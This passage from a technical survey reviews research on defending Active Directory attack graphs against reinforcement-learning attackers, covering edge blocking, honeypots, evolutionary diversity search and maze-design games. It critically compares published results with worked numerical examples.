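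A greedy method picks one attacker goal at a time and blocks the cheapest set of actions needed to prevent it. In tests, it came close to the optimal value. On the larger problems it used about a tenth of the memory of the exact method but was often slower.

All of these problems are deterministic, so every action succeeds. Random failures are easy to add if the attacker can retry without limit, because the program can replace the cost of one attempt with the average cost of retrying until the action succeeds. For example, an action that costs 2 per attempt and succeeds one time in four costs 8 on average. This does not cover the Active Directory game, where a failed edge stays closed and any attempt may end the attack.

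To handle uncertain outcomes in general, Letchford and Vorobeychik have the attacker solve an MDP. The same loop works, but the program now needs variables for every state. It ran out of memory on anything larger than their small intrusion example, which had 13 to 16 attacker actions. With 16 actions, it used about 20 times as much memory as the deterministic version and took at least ten times as long. Allowing general uncertainty reduced the limit from 490 actions to 16.

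*Plan Interdiction Games* (Vorobeychik and Pritchard, 2018) later applied plan interdiction to patching, and reports that an administrator can significantly reduce a network's exposure by patching relatively few well-chosen vulnerabilities.

### Searching the attacker's options

In *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2015) keep the uncertainty and search the attacker's decisions directly. The defender adds at most k honeypots, which are fake copies of real hosts, and blocks nothing. An attacker who touches a honeypot is caught at once. The attacker knows how many honeypots of each type there are but cannot tell them from real hosts.

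If a network has one real database server and the defender adds two fake ones (honeypots), an attacker who picks one of the three at random hits a honeypot with probability 2/3. In an example attack graph, an exploit against the database costs 5, works with probability 0.45 and brings a reward of 1,000. Without honeypots, a single attempt considered on its own is worth 0.45 × 1,000 − 5 = 445 to the attacker. Two honeypots reduce the chance of success to 0.45 / 3 = 0.15, so the attempt is worth 0.15 × 1,000 − 5 = 145.

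Each state of the attacker's MDP records what the attacker has achieved, which types of host it has touched and which actions are still worth considering. The program searches the decision tree depth first and stores the value of each state it visits, much as in the Active Directory calculation. It treats identical hosts as one type, so a group of 20 identical workstations appears only once in the attack graph.

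Two kinds of pruning keep the search manageable. One uses a theorem about actions that have the same effect: the attacker should try them in order of success probability divided by cost, highest first. In the example, a malicious email and an exploit against the firewall each give access to the network. The email works with probability 0.23 and costs 2, a ratio of 0.115. The exploit works with probability 0.27 and costs 5, a ratio of 0.054. The attacker should send the email first, so the program need not examine the opposite order. The proof does not cover actions that might touch a honeypot, so the program does not prune their orderings.

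The program also calculates an upper bound for each branch by assuming that actions are free and honeypots harmless. It skips any branch whose bound is lower than the value another branch is known to give.

Durkota and colleagues run this search for every possible placement of the honeypots. This is feasible because only the number of honeypots of each type matters. With three types of host and up to five honeypots, there are 56 placements.

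Their timing tests used one processor core and 10 GB of memory. They tested small networks, varying either the number of vulnerabilities on a workstation, up to about 16, or the number of workstations, up to about seven. Their plots of the time taken to compute one optimal attack use a scale from a millisecond to 100 seconds. The ordering rule helped most on workstations with many vulnerabilities, where the attacker has many interchangeable ways in.

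### Changing the starting state

In the six-edge example, a block changed only the attacker's initial state. *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2018) builds a general method on this idea. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of separate variables, which here are all yes-or-no. The defender can flip some of them, at a cost, before the attacker starts. To remove an action, one adds a variable that must be true for the action to be possible, and the defender sets it to false.

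Solving an MDP gives a best action and a value for every state, including every state the defender might choose as the start, so the attacker's problem needs solving only once. If V(x) is the value of starting in state x, the defender chooses the x that minimises V(x) plus the cost of the flips. The defender's problem no longer has a maximisation inside the minimisation.

V is the obstacle because it has a value for every state, and sixty yes-or-no variables give 2^60 states, about 10^18. Panda and Vorobeychik approximate V by a weighted sum of parity functions. Each parity function depends on a subset of the variables and equals +1 if an even number of them are true and −1 if an odd number are. A weighted sum over every subset could represent any V exactly, but it would need 2^60 terms, so they keep only a small selection.

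Parity is easy to express in an integer program. If n variables in the subset are true, the program includes the constraint n = 2h + k, where h is a whole number and k is 0 or 1, and the function equals 1 − 2k. For example, three true variables give h = 1, k = 1 and a value of −1. A solver can then find the starting state that is exactly optimal for the approximate V, though that state may not be optimal for the true V. *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2017) used the same representation earlier for a defender who removes actions.

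The 2018 paper also presents versions that learn the values by reinforcement learning, using either parity functions or a neural network. With the network, the defender uses local search, for instance flipping one variable at a time and keeping each flip that helps. These versions scaled better than the one that solved the factored MDP.

The tests covered up to 60 variables, and the running times appear only in plots whose axes run from about 1,000 to 100,000 seconds. The problems concerned computer maintenance, course selection and wildfires, which the two researchers admit have little to do with security. All the methods reached similar results and clearly beat random changes and no changes. The true optimum was not known at this size, so similar results could also mean that the methods share the same error.

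### What an exact optimum can establish

On the R500 graphs, Goel and colleagues found that even the best possible set of five blocked edges leaves the attacker with an average success rate of 86.32%. They calculated this figure exactly, so a weak search cannot explain it. To do better on these graphs, the defender needs a larger budget or permission to block other edges. Researchers can also check learned estimates against exact values.

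The optimum is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. When Goel and colleagues drew failure and detection probabilities independently, the optimal defence left the attacker with 89.73%. When they made the two negatively correlated, it left 84.45%. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to a real network.

None of these exact methods can handle a graph close to the size of a large company's, which may have tens of thousands of edges. The number of computers is a poor guide to whether a network can be solved, because the computation needed depends on the number of non-splitting paths. R500, with 500 computers, was manageable partly because only 7% of its nodes could reach DA. A real network of the same size with messier permissions could easily be too hard to solve.

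## Searching for configurations with a trained attacker

The exact calculation stopped at networks of 500 computers, so for larger networks the defender needs an approximation of the best attacker. Training a new attacker against each candidate configuration would take far too long. In the 2025 journal article, Goel and colleagues' reduced graph for 1,000 computers has 35 routes (the non-splitting paths described earlier), so it has at most 35 block-worthy edges and at most 324,632 ways to block five of them. At an hour of training per configuration, one machine would need up to 37 years to try them all.

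Goel and colleagues (2023) trained a single attacker against many configurations at once and let the defender change the configurations during training. The defender judged each configuration with the attacker's critic, the network that predicts future reward.

### One attacker in twenty configurations

As in the exact calculation, the attacker's starting state represents each block as failed routes. The attacker needs no other information about the defence, so the same two networks can be used against any configuration.

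This coding also lets the networks carry experience from one configuration to another. Suppose one configuration closes routes 1 and 2, and another closes routes 1 and 3. An attacker who fails on route 3 in the first is in the same state as one who fails on route 2 in the second, so anything the networks learn about that state in one configuration holds in the other.

The attacker learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor–critic algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. The program plays for a while with the current actor, then computes an advantage for each action, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If the critic estimated a 0.4 chance of reaching Domain Admin (DA) from some state and the attacker went on to reach it, the attacker's action in that state has an advantage of roughly 0.6.

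PPO limits how far a single batch of experience can move the actor. Write A for the advantage, and r for the action's new probability divided by its old one. The actor is adjusted to maximise the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2. An action with probability 0.30 and a positive advantage therefore gains nothing more once its probability reaches 0.36. Such caution is useful in this game because the reward is either 0 or 1, and a poor choice of route sometimes wins by luck.

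Goel lists the full settings in her thesis. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The defender draws 20 configurations at random, each with five blocked edges, and the program converts each into a starting state.
2. One actor and one critic play in all 20 configurations in parallel. Each epoch of training consists of 80,000 steps, and a step is one attempt on a route.
3. After every 20 epochs, the critic scores the configurations. The defender runs 20,000 iterations of evolutionary search and replaces configurations that are good for the attacker.
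4. Training continues with the same actor and critic, which meet the new configurations as soon as the next attacks begin.
5. After 700 epochs, or 1,200 on the two larger graphs, the defender keeps the configuration with the lowest attacker success rate. The researchers then simulate 5,000 attacks on it.

On the 1,000-computer graph, the attacker makes 56 million attempts in total and the defender runs 35 rounds of search. The search produces 700,000 candidate configurations, many of them repeats. Simulating 5,000 attacks on each would take 3.5 billion simulated attacks. The critic instead scores a candidate from its starting state alone, in one pass through a small network.

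That score has two defects. First, the critic learns to predict the current actor's reward, so it estimates J(e, π) for a half-trained policy rather than the achievable reward V*(e). Second, Goel's settings discount the reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a success on the tenth attempt counts as only about 0.91 of a success. This makes a configuration that only slows the attacker down look slightly safer than it is. Every success in the final 5,000 attacks counts in full.

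### New plans within the same budget

The evolutionary search represents a configuration as a list with one entry per block-worthy edge, B for blocked and N for not blocked. It creates each new configuration, or offspring, by mutation or crossover with equal probability. In both cases it first draws a number x from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so x is 0 or 1 with probability 0.37 each, 2 with probability 0.18, and larger with probability 0.08.

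Mutation takes one plan, removes x of its blocks at random and adds x blocks elsewhere. With x = 1, a plan that blocks edges 2 and 5 might become one that blocks edges 2 and 6.

Crossover combines two plans by changing the first to block x edges that only the second blocks and unblock x edges that only the first blocks. If the first plan blocks edges 2 and 5, the second blocks edges 1 and 4, and x is 1, the offspring might block edges 2 and 4. The newly blocked edge comes from a plan that was already good enough to be in the population, whereas mutation picks one at random.

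Both operations add as many blocks as they remove, so every offspring has exactly k blocks. When x is 0, the offspring is a copy of its parent.

The offspring's score must then lie within 0.1 of the best score found so far. If the best plan holds the attacker to 0.42 according to the critic, an offspring with a score of 0.49 is admitted and one with 0.55 is not. Read literally, the rule would also reject an offspring that beat the best score by more than 0.1, so Goel and colleagues always admit an offspring with a new best score and remove the plan with the worst score.

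### Which plan has to go

After any other admission, the population has one plan too many. Evolutionary diversity optimisation (EDO) discards the plan that contributes least to variety, whereas plain evolution would discard the one with the worst score. Variety here means how evenly the population blocks the block-worthy edges.

For each plan, the program counts how many of the other plans block each edge and sorts these counts from highest to lowest. It compares the sorted lists by their first entries, then by their second if those tie, and so on. It then removes the plan with the lowest list.

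In a made-up example, six edges are worth blocking, the defender can block two of them, and the population has four plans, A to D. Mutating D has just produced a fifth plan, E. Together, the five plans block edges 1 and 2 three times each and the other four edges once each.

| Plan | Edges blocked | Critic's score | Counts for edges 1–6 without this plan | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 0.42 | 2, 3, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
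| B | 1, 2 | 0.44 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 4 | 0.47 | 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| D | 2, 5 | 0.45 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| E | 2, 6 | 0.49 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Only the list without B starts with a 2, so B goes, although it has the second-best score. Plain evolution would have removed E and been left with the original four. The average score in the population rises from 0.445 to about 0.458, which is slightly worse for the defender, but the surviving plans now cover all six edges. (Goel and colleagues add that a plan close to the best score should stay. Every plan in the table is close in that sense, so the example follows their printed algorithm.)

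The measure is based on edges rather than whole plans, so it can miss duplicate plans. For example, four plans that block edges {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 2} and {3, 4} use each edge twice, as do four that block {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The measure rates the two populations as equally diverse, even though the first contains only two different plans. The published rule does not exclude duplicates, and more than a third of all offspring start out as copies.

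### Why keep a plan that scores worse?

Discarding B in favour of E makes sense only because the critic's scores are approximate. Goel and colleagues argue in the journal article that the "best" plan according to an approximate score means little. The problem gets worse as the defender compares more plans. Suppose 100 plans all hold the attacker to 45%, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 37.5% on average. A defender who keeps only the best-scoring plans therefore collects those on which the critic errs most in the defender's favour. Near-identical plans also tend to share the same error, because the critic receives almost the same input for each.

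The training loop partly corrects this. Once an overrated plan enters the population, the attacker plays against it, and the critic's prediction for it should move towards what the attacker achieves.

The attacker also learns to beat some configurations sooner than others. After 100 epochs, it might succeed 20% of the time in one configuration and 25% in a second, but after 700 epochs those rates might be 45% and 35%. A strict ranking at the early check would discard the second configuration, which is the better defence. The band of 0.1 keeps both, so the defender discards only configurations in which the attacker is clearly doing well.

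Varied configurations also help train the attacker. If every training configuration blocked edge 1, the attacker would never learn to use that edge, and its critic could badly misestimate the value of a configuration that leaves it open. A population that blocks all edges about equally often gives the attacker some practice with each edge both open and blocked. This supports measuring variety by how often each edge is blocked more than it supports any measure of distance between whole configurations.

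Training against so many configurations would take a lot of computation if the attacker had to learn each one from scratch. Goel and colleagues point out that configurations differ mainly in what they call the "opening games", while the later stages of an attack are much the same. An attacker that gets past the blocks therefore often faces a familiar situation. Even at the start, two plans for the 1,000-computer graph with no block in common leave the same 25 of the 35 routes open, if each block closes one route.

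These explanations are plausible, but no experiment separates them. On the 1,000-computer graph, finding plans with a low critic score is easy, because the critic network is small enough that it could score all 324,632 plans within minutes. The evolutionary search is more valuable there for choosing 20 good plans to train the attacker against. The 4,000-computer graph has 111 routes and up to 128 million plans, so the defender also needs the search to find plans with low scores.

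### Results on networks of 1,000 to 4,000 computers

Goel and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 computers. The largest graph has 12,001 nodes and 45,780 edges. They averaged each result over five random seeds, and explain in the journal article that training took too long to use more.

Each edge has a failure probability and a detection probability, assigned in one of three ways. In the independent version, both are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 0.2. In the other two, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, with a correlation between them of either 0.5 or −0.5. A positive correlation might describe a company that puts its strong passwords and its monitoring in the same places. With a negative correlation, edges that are hard to get through tend to be poorly monitored. About 2% of draws from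 this normal distribution are negative and need correcting before they can serve as probabilities.

Two other methods served as baselines for the diversity search. Plain evolution used the same reinforcement-learning attacker but discarded the plan with the worst score. Greedy blocking chose edges one at a time, each time taking the one that most reduced the attacker's success. The table gives the attacker's success rate in per cent, so lower is better for the defender.

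| Computers | Defender's method | Independent | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | Average | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Diversity search | 40.16 | 41.36 | 41.51 | 41.01 | 44–47 |
| 1,000 | Plain evolution | 41.69 | 48.45 | 42.89 | 44.34 | 44–48 |
| 1,000 | Greedy | 56.45 | 47.86 | 47.88 | 50.73 | 43–47 |
| 2,000 | Diversity search | 25.09 | 32.45 | 30.44 | 29.33 | 113–120 |
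| 2,000 | Plain evolution | 28.13 | 35.51 | 37.28 | 33.64 | 113–119 |
| 2,000 | Greedy | 33.43 | 34.30 | 40.06 | 35.93 | 114–116 |
| 4,000 | Diversity search | 22.02 | 17.29 | 21.81 | 20.37 | 121–138 |
| 4,000 | Plain evolution | 22.78 | 21.87 | 24.71 | 23.12 | 121–135 |
| 4,000 | Greedy | 25.16 | 24.18 | 22.34 | 23.89 | 121–127 |

The diversity search came first in all nine settings. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.5 to 6.8 percentage points, and with only five seeds per setting, the smallest leads could easily be due to chance. Plain evolution did better than greedy blocking on average, but greedy blocking beat it in three of the nine settings, so the order of those two is less certain.

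Greedy blocking was nearly 10 points behind the diversity search on the smallest of these graphs but only 3.5 points behind on the largest. It misses blocks that work only in combination, a weakness that Guo and colleagues demonstrated for the committed attacker. On all three graphs, the average greedy result is within 0.1 of the average for the diversity search, so the acceptance band is wide enough that it could include plans no better than greedy ones.

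Goel and colleagues also trained attackers against ten randomly generated plans on each of the two smaller graphs. These attackers succeeded 51.96% of the time on the 1,000-computer graph and 48.04% on the 2,000-computer graph. The set-up was not identical, so comparisons with these figures are rough. Choosing five edges carefully seems to lower the trained attacker's success by about 11 percentage points on the first graph and 19 on the second, while greedy blocking on the first graph was barely better than random blocking.

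The run times hardly depend on the defender's method, presumably because most of the time is spent training the attacker. Each run used 20 processor cores.

The fall from 41% to 20% does not show that large networks are safer, because the generated graphs have different routes and the attacker starts each one from nodes chosen for being far from DA. The attacker also trained for 1,200 epochs on both of the larger graphs, although the number of routes rose from 42 to 111. Part of the drop from 29% to 20% may therefore be due to incomplete training.

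### Learning the value directly

The 2022 method of Goel and colleagues has no actor. A neural network takes a state and estimates V(s), the best attacker's chance of reaching DA from there, and the attacker picks whichever route leads to the highest expected estimate. The researchers first teach the network the final states, whose values are known. For all other states, they train it to satisfy the Bellman recursion by reducing the squared error

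( V(s) − max over a of the sum over s′ of Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )²

For example, suppose the network estimates a state's value at 0.30. The best available route leads with probability 0.7 to a state valued at 0.60 and with probability 0.2 to one valued at 0.10. The right-hand side is then 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.44, so training raises the first estimate from 0.30 towards 0.44.

Because its target takes a maximum, this network is trained to estimate V*, whereas the PPO critic estimates the results of the current actor. But the target consists of the network's own estimates, so if the 0.60 is wrong, the error spreads to earlier states. Taking a maximum also favours whichever route the network overrates. The method also requires the probability of every outcome, while a PPO attacker only needs to try a route and observe what happens.

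To collect states for training, the program picks a plan from the population and plays an attack from that plan's starting state. Half the time it takes the action that looks best, and half the time a random one in case the estimates are misleading. In each of 100 rounds, the network trains for 500 epochs and the defender then runs 10,000 iterations of the same diversity search to produce 100 plans. In about 3% of the runs on the graphs with 1,000 and 2,000 computers, the error was still large at the end.

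Goel and colleagues later attributed this method's weaker results to forgetting. The network trains against one plan at a time and loses some of what it learned about the previous one, while the PPO attacker trains against all 20 together.

In 2025, Goel and colleagues kept the Bellman training but replaced the plain network with a graph neural network. In a plain network, each input belongs to one numbered route, and the input doesn't show which routes connect. A graph neural network works on the attack graph itself. Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after five layers a node's numbers can reflect conditions up to five edges away. The network then averages over the nodes and returns a single probability.

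Each edge has a mark showing whether the defender has blocked it. Each node starts with five numbers, the success probabilities of five short paths from that node to DA, each calculated as if the attacker were committed to that path. To make sure the paths differ enough to be informative, the researchers divide the number of edges that two paths share by the number of distinct edges in both, and keep the pair only if the result is below 0.4. Two four-edge paths that share two edges pass, with a result of 2/6, or 0.33, but they would fail if they shared three, because the result would be 3/5, or 0.6.

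Both value-learning papers compare diversity search with plain evolution and greedy blocking. They report averages over ten graph instances, again with five blocked edges.

| Attacker's value network | Computers | Diversity search | Plain evolution | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (2022) | 1,000 | 42.14% | 43.04% | 52.35% |
| Plain (2022) | 2,000 | 33.51% | 34.62% | 40.01% |
| Graph (2025) | 1,000 | 45.82% | 45.95% | 51.19% |
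| Graph (2025) | 2,000 | 37.82% | 38.68% | 43.59% |

Both plain evolution and the diversity search clearly beat greedy blocking here. The benefit of diversity is 0.1 to 1.1 points, much smaller than the 2.8 to 4.3 points in the experiments with PPO. When failure and detection were negatively correlated, plain evolution did slightly better than the diversity search on both graphs and with both networks. The 2025 paper suggests that plain evolution may exploit the trade-off between failure and detection better. With a PPO attacker, however, the diversity search won under negative correlation on all three graphs, so that explanation cannot be general.

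Diversity may matter more with PPO because its attacker trains on a population of only 20 plans, compared with 100 in the value-learning methods. If the plans in such a small population became nearly identical, the attacker would have very little to learn from. The larger gap could also be partly noise, because the PPO averages are taken over half as many instances.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

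For 1,000 computers, the reported figures are 41.01% with PPO, 42.14% with the plain value network and 45.82% with the graph network. These figures don't reliably rank the defences, because a low figure can come from a weak attacker as well as from a good plan. For example, a plan that would hold the best possible attacker to 50% is reported at 42% if the trained attacker falls eight points short. It then looks better than a plan measured at 46% against the best possible attacker, although the second plan is the better defence. The graph network's higher figure may simply reflect a stronger attacker.

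The 2023 experiments have the same problem. The main comparison paired each defender's method with an attacker trained on that method's own configurations, so the attackers differed as well as the defences.

The graph instances differ too. Each seed has its own entry nodes and blockable edges, and the PPO experiments used five seeds, while those with the plain value network used ten. The 2022 and 2025 papers report the same exact optimum on the 500-computer graphs, to the last digit, which suggests that they used the same instances at that size. This doesn't show whether they also shared the larger instances, and the attackers would still differ if they did.

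A fairer test uses the same kind of attacker against both sets of plans. Goel and colleagues report doing this for PPO and the plain value network, with five seeds for each, by training a PPO attacker for 150 epochs on the final plans from both methods.

| Computers | Source of the plans | Independent | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | PPO method | 40.16% | 41.36% | 41.51% | 41.01% |
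| 1,000 | Plain value network | 42.02% | 44.76% | 41.53% (300 epochs) | 42.77% |
| 2,000 | PPO method | 25.09% | 32.45% | 30.44% | 29.33% |
| 2,000 | Plain value network | 30.31% | 30.17% (300 epochs) | 30.85% | 30.44% |

The newer method did better on average, by 1.8 points on the smaller graph and 1.1 on the larger. The older method did better with 2,000 computers and positive correlation, where the attacker scored 30.17% against its plans and 32.45% against the newer method's. Goel and colleagues doubled the PPO attacker's training where it at first did slightly worse than the value-network attacker, and those older plans were one such case. Extra training tends to raise the attacker's score, so the older method's win is more convincing than it looks. With 1,000 computers and negative correlation, the attacker again had double training against only the older plans, so the newer method's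 0.02-point lead there is worthless as evidence.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the figures for the newer plans are identical to those in the main experiment, where the attackers trained for 700 or 1,200 epochs alongside the search. If Goel and colleagues reused those figures, the newer plans faced attackers with far more training than those the older plans faced, and the newer method's advantage could be larger than the table shows.

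Results for the older plans also show how much the choice of instances and attacker can matter. On the graph with 2,000 computers, the older method's own value-network attacker averaged 33.51% against its plans over ten seeds, while the PPO attacker averaged 30.44% over five seeds against plans from the same method. This three-point difference is nearly three times the newer method's lead on that graph. The journal article sets the ten-seed and five-seed averages side by side, which makes the lead look like 4.2 points.

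The newer PPO method also needs far more computation. A run with the plain value network took between 8 and 18 hours on one core. If all 20 cores were busy throughout, the PPO method used about 60 times as much computation on the 1,000-computer graph and about 165 times as much on the 2,000-computer graph, which is a lot for a gain of one or two percentage points. The two methods can't be compared on the 4,000-computer graph because the plain value network could not handle a graph of that size.

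## Experiments in mazes, games and other configurable environments

On the larger Active Directory graphs, nobody knows how well the best attacker would do, so it is hard to judge either side's method. Researchers outside network security have studied similar games in mazes, where a simple program can quickly find the best route to compare with a learner's. In *Learning to Design Games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) study a maze designer with the same objective as the Active Directory defender.

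### Mazes built against a learner

The maze is a square grid. The agent starts in the north-west corner and tries to reach the south-east corner in as few moves as possible, while the environment places walls to make the journey longer. In one version the walls are soft, meaning that each cell except the last has a probability of stopping an agent that tries to enter it. These probabilities add up to 1, and none may exceed 0.5. The environment can change the probabilities by small amounts, so it can follow a gradient.

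Zhang and colleagues find that gradient by swapping the two roles. In the dual MDP, the environment is the decision-maker. Its state is the pair (s, a) of the agent's state and action, its action is the choice of the next state s′, and its policy is the transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy, held fixed, becomes part of the dynamics. Both MDPs produce the same sequences of events with the same probabilities, so the standard policy-gradient formula for agents also works for the environment:

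gradient of J = E[ ∇ log P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here V(s′) is the agent's expected reward from s′ onwards. Suppose an attempt fails with probability x. The agent ends up in a state worth 0.2 if it fails and 0.6 if it succeeds. The formula gives x × (1/x) × 0.2 − (1 − x) × (1/(1 − x)) × 0.6 = −0.4, so raising x by 0.01 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.004.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best use of the soft walls on a 5×5 grid is to put 0.5 on each of the two cells next to the start, or on each of the two next to the end. The agent has to enter one of them and needs two attempts on average, which raises its average journey from eight moves to nine. The gradient method found one of these placements against both a planner that always plays optimally and a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the value of each move.

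Solid walls cannot be changed by small amounts, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network, the generator, to place them. The generator starts from an empty map, adds one wall at a time and determines when the maze is finished. The agent then plays the maze, and the generator's reward is the number of moves the agent needed. A validity check forbids any wall that would cut the agent off completely. The table gives the number of moves each of four agents needed in the best maze found against it.

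| Agent | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal planner | 16 | 22 | 30 | 38 |
| Depth-first search | 28 | 44 | 64 | 86 |
| Right-hand rule | 28 | 40 | 56 | 74 |
| DQN | 10 | 16 | 30 | 87 |

The generator built quite different mazes for different agents. Against the planner, it produced one long, narrow corridor without forks. The depth-first agent, which explores every unvisited cell before it turns back, faced wide rooms with a single entrance and walked through each cell in them twice. The agent that keeps a wall on its right faced zigzag walls in a highly symmetric layout. Against the DQN, the generator built forks.

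The DQN results contain two errors. On the 5×5 grid, the generator's best maze delayed the DQN for only 10 moves, although the maze built against the planner takes any agent at least 16, so the search missed a much better maze. On the 8×8 grid, the DQN needed 87 moves, but the generator never delayed the planner for more than 38, so most of the 87 probably reflects the learner's weakness. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately limited the DQN's size and training time. Training was also erratic, because the DQN sometimes improved suddenly and mazes that had delayed it no longer did.

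A poorly trained attacker on an attack graph could mislead the defender in the same way. The planner's results are closer to the committed-attacker game, since closing cells to lengthen the shortest path is a form of shortest-path interdiction. They don't show how well the generator would perform against an adaptive attacker, and no planner can quickly compute such an attacker's best policy.

### Searching a learned space of worlds

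In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) searched for worlds in which already trained agents score very low or very high. They first trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each world into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a world. Their "World Agent" then searched over possible lists, using either an evolution strategy or Bayesian optimisation, instead of building worlds piece by piece.

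In a racing game, the search found a track with many sharp corners on which the agent consistently crashed and scored 0.13. The agent scored 0.99 on its best track, which was roughly rectangular. In a game where four agents harvest resources that grow back faster in clusters, the average reward was 0.61. The search lowered it to 0.05 by spreading the resources out, and raised it to 0.92 by grouping them and removing walls.

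These minima are values of J(e, π) for a fixed policy π, so they don't measure what a retrained agent could achieve. The harvest result would probably hold after retraining, because resources that are far apart grow back slowly whatever the agents do. The racing result is less certain. When Everett and colleagues trained new agents on tracks where the first ones crashed more than half the time, the crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, so at least some of the danger came from the first agents' driving. The reward also fell by 5%, because the new agents drove more slowly.

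### Levels that nobody can solve

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) looks for environments that would teach an agent something. It describes how a minimax adversary, a program that sets a maze's parameters purely to minimise the agent's reward, walls off the goal. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) acknowledges that the adversary has then succeeded at its task, but the agent has no opportunity to learn.

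Their remedy is a second learner, the antagonist, which plays the same level as the agent being trained, the protagonist. The adversary now maximises regret, which is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. If nobody can reach the goal, both score 0 and so does the adversary. A made-up example shows the difference:

| Level | Antagonist's reward | Protagonist's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
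| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long maze | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Short maze | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The minimax adversary picks the first level, which is the one a network defender wants, while the regret-maximising adversary picks the second. Choosing the long maze as the final configuration would be a serious mistake, because a skilled attacker succeeds there 60% of the time.

A defender could still use regret to train the attacker. It would select configurations where the current attacker does much worse than another attacker already has, and where its critic is also likely to underestimate the risk. Goel and colleagues instead select training configurations by low critic scores and variety, so the attacker gets no extra practice where it is weakest.

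A company can easily make its network unsolvable for the attacker by revoking every access right that leads to Domain Admin (DA). V*(e) is then 0, but the company's own administrators are locked out too. The defender's problem is difficult only because the defender's choices are restricted. Goel and colleagues let the defender block five edges and exclude some edges from blocking. The soft-walled maze limits its walls to a total of 1 and a cap of 0.5 per cell; with a total of 2 and no cap, the environment could put a solid wall on both cells next to the end, leaving nothing to optimise. In the World Agent, the autoencoder is a looser constraint, since it learned from worlds generated by a handwritten program.

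The rule for solid walls is unsuited to security problems because it guarantees a way through for the agent that the defender is trying to stop. A company needs that guarantee for its employees but wants to keep intruders out. A faithful model would therefore list the routes that legitimate users need and let the defender close all the others. The limit on the number of blocks is only a rough substitute for such a list.

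### Differentiating through the attacker's response

Zhang and colleagues hold the agent's policy fixed while the environment takes a step, and retrain the agent afterwards. This resembles the mistake of testing a changed network against the old attacker, but for small steps in a zero-sum game it is correct. Write θ for the configuration's adjustable parameters and π*(θ) for the best response. By the chain rule,

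d/dθ J(θ, π*(θ)) = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂π × dπ*/dθ

When the attacker plays a best response, a small change in its policy gains it nothing to first order, so the second term is zero. By Danskin's theorem, if the best response is unique, the gradient of V* equals the gradient of the attacker's value with that policy held fixed. This argument does not hold if the attacker is only partly trained.

The second term matters when the two sides want different things, for example when an intruder wants payroll records and the company mainly fears losing control of its domain. Research on bilevel reinforcement learning covers this more general case, in which a leader sets parameters and a follower solves the resulting MDP. The full derivative is called the hypergradient.

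One way to obtain dπ*/dθ is the implicit function theorem. Let φ be the weights of the follower's policy and F(θ, φ) the follower's objective. At an optimum, the derivative of F with respect to φ is zero, and it must stay zero as θ changes, which gives

dφ*/dθ = −(F_φφ)⁻¹ F_φθ

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. If F = θφ − φ², for instance, then F_φφ = −2 and F_φθ = 1, so the formula gives 1/2. This agrees with the exact optimum, φ* = θ/2. For a policy network with 100,000 weights, F_φφ is a matrix with ten billion entries, and the formula fails altogether if the matrix has no inverse.

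Recent methods avoid the matrix by giving the follower a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. The follower then has a unique best response, which chooses action b in state s with probability

exp( (Q(s, b) − V(s)) / β )

where Q(s, b) is the value of the action, V(s) is the value of the state, both including the bonus, and β is the bonus's weight. Suppose an attacker has two routes worth 0.50 and 0.48. With β = 0.1 it takes the better one 55% of the time, and with β = 0.01 it does so 88% of the time. Small changes in the environment therefore shift these probabilities smoothly. However, this attacker knowingly takes the worse route some of the time, so its reward is slightly below V*(e).

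*Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) uses this smooth response for environments whose transition probabilities the leader can adjust. Earlier estimators needed data on the follower trying different actions from the same state, which rarely happens in ordinary play in a large environment. The new estimator needs only data from ordinary play, and it performed better than an earlier method when regularisation was weak and when there were many adjustable parameters. Its convergence guarantee comes from a 2024 paper by Thoma and colleagues, because both methods estimate the same gradient. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) studies the same kind of game and assumes that the leader knows the transition probabilities, as the Active Directory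 defender does.

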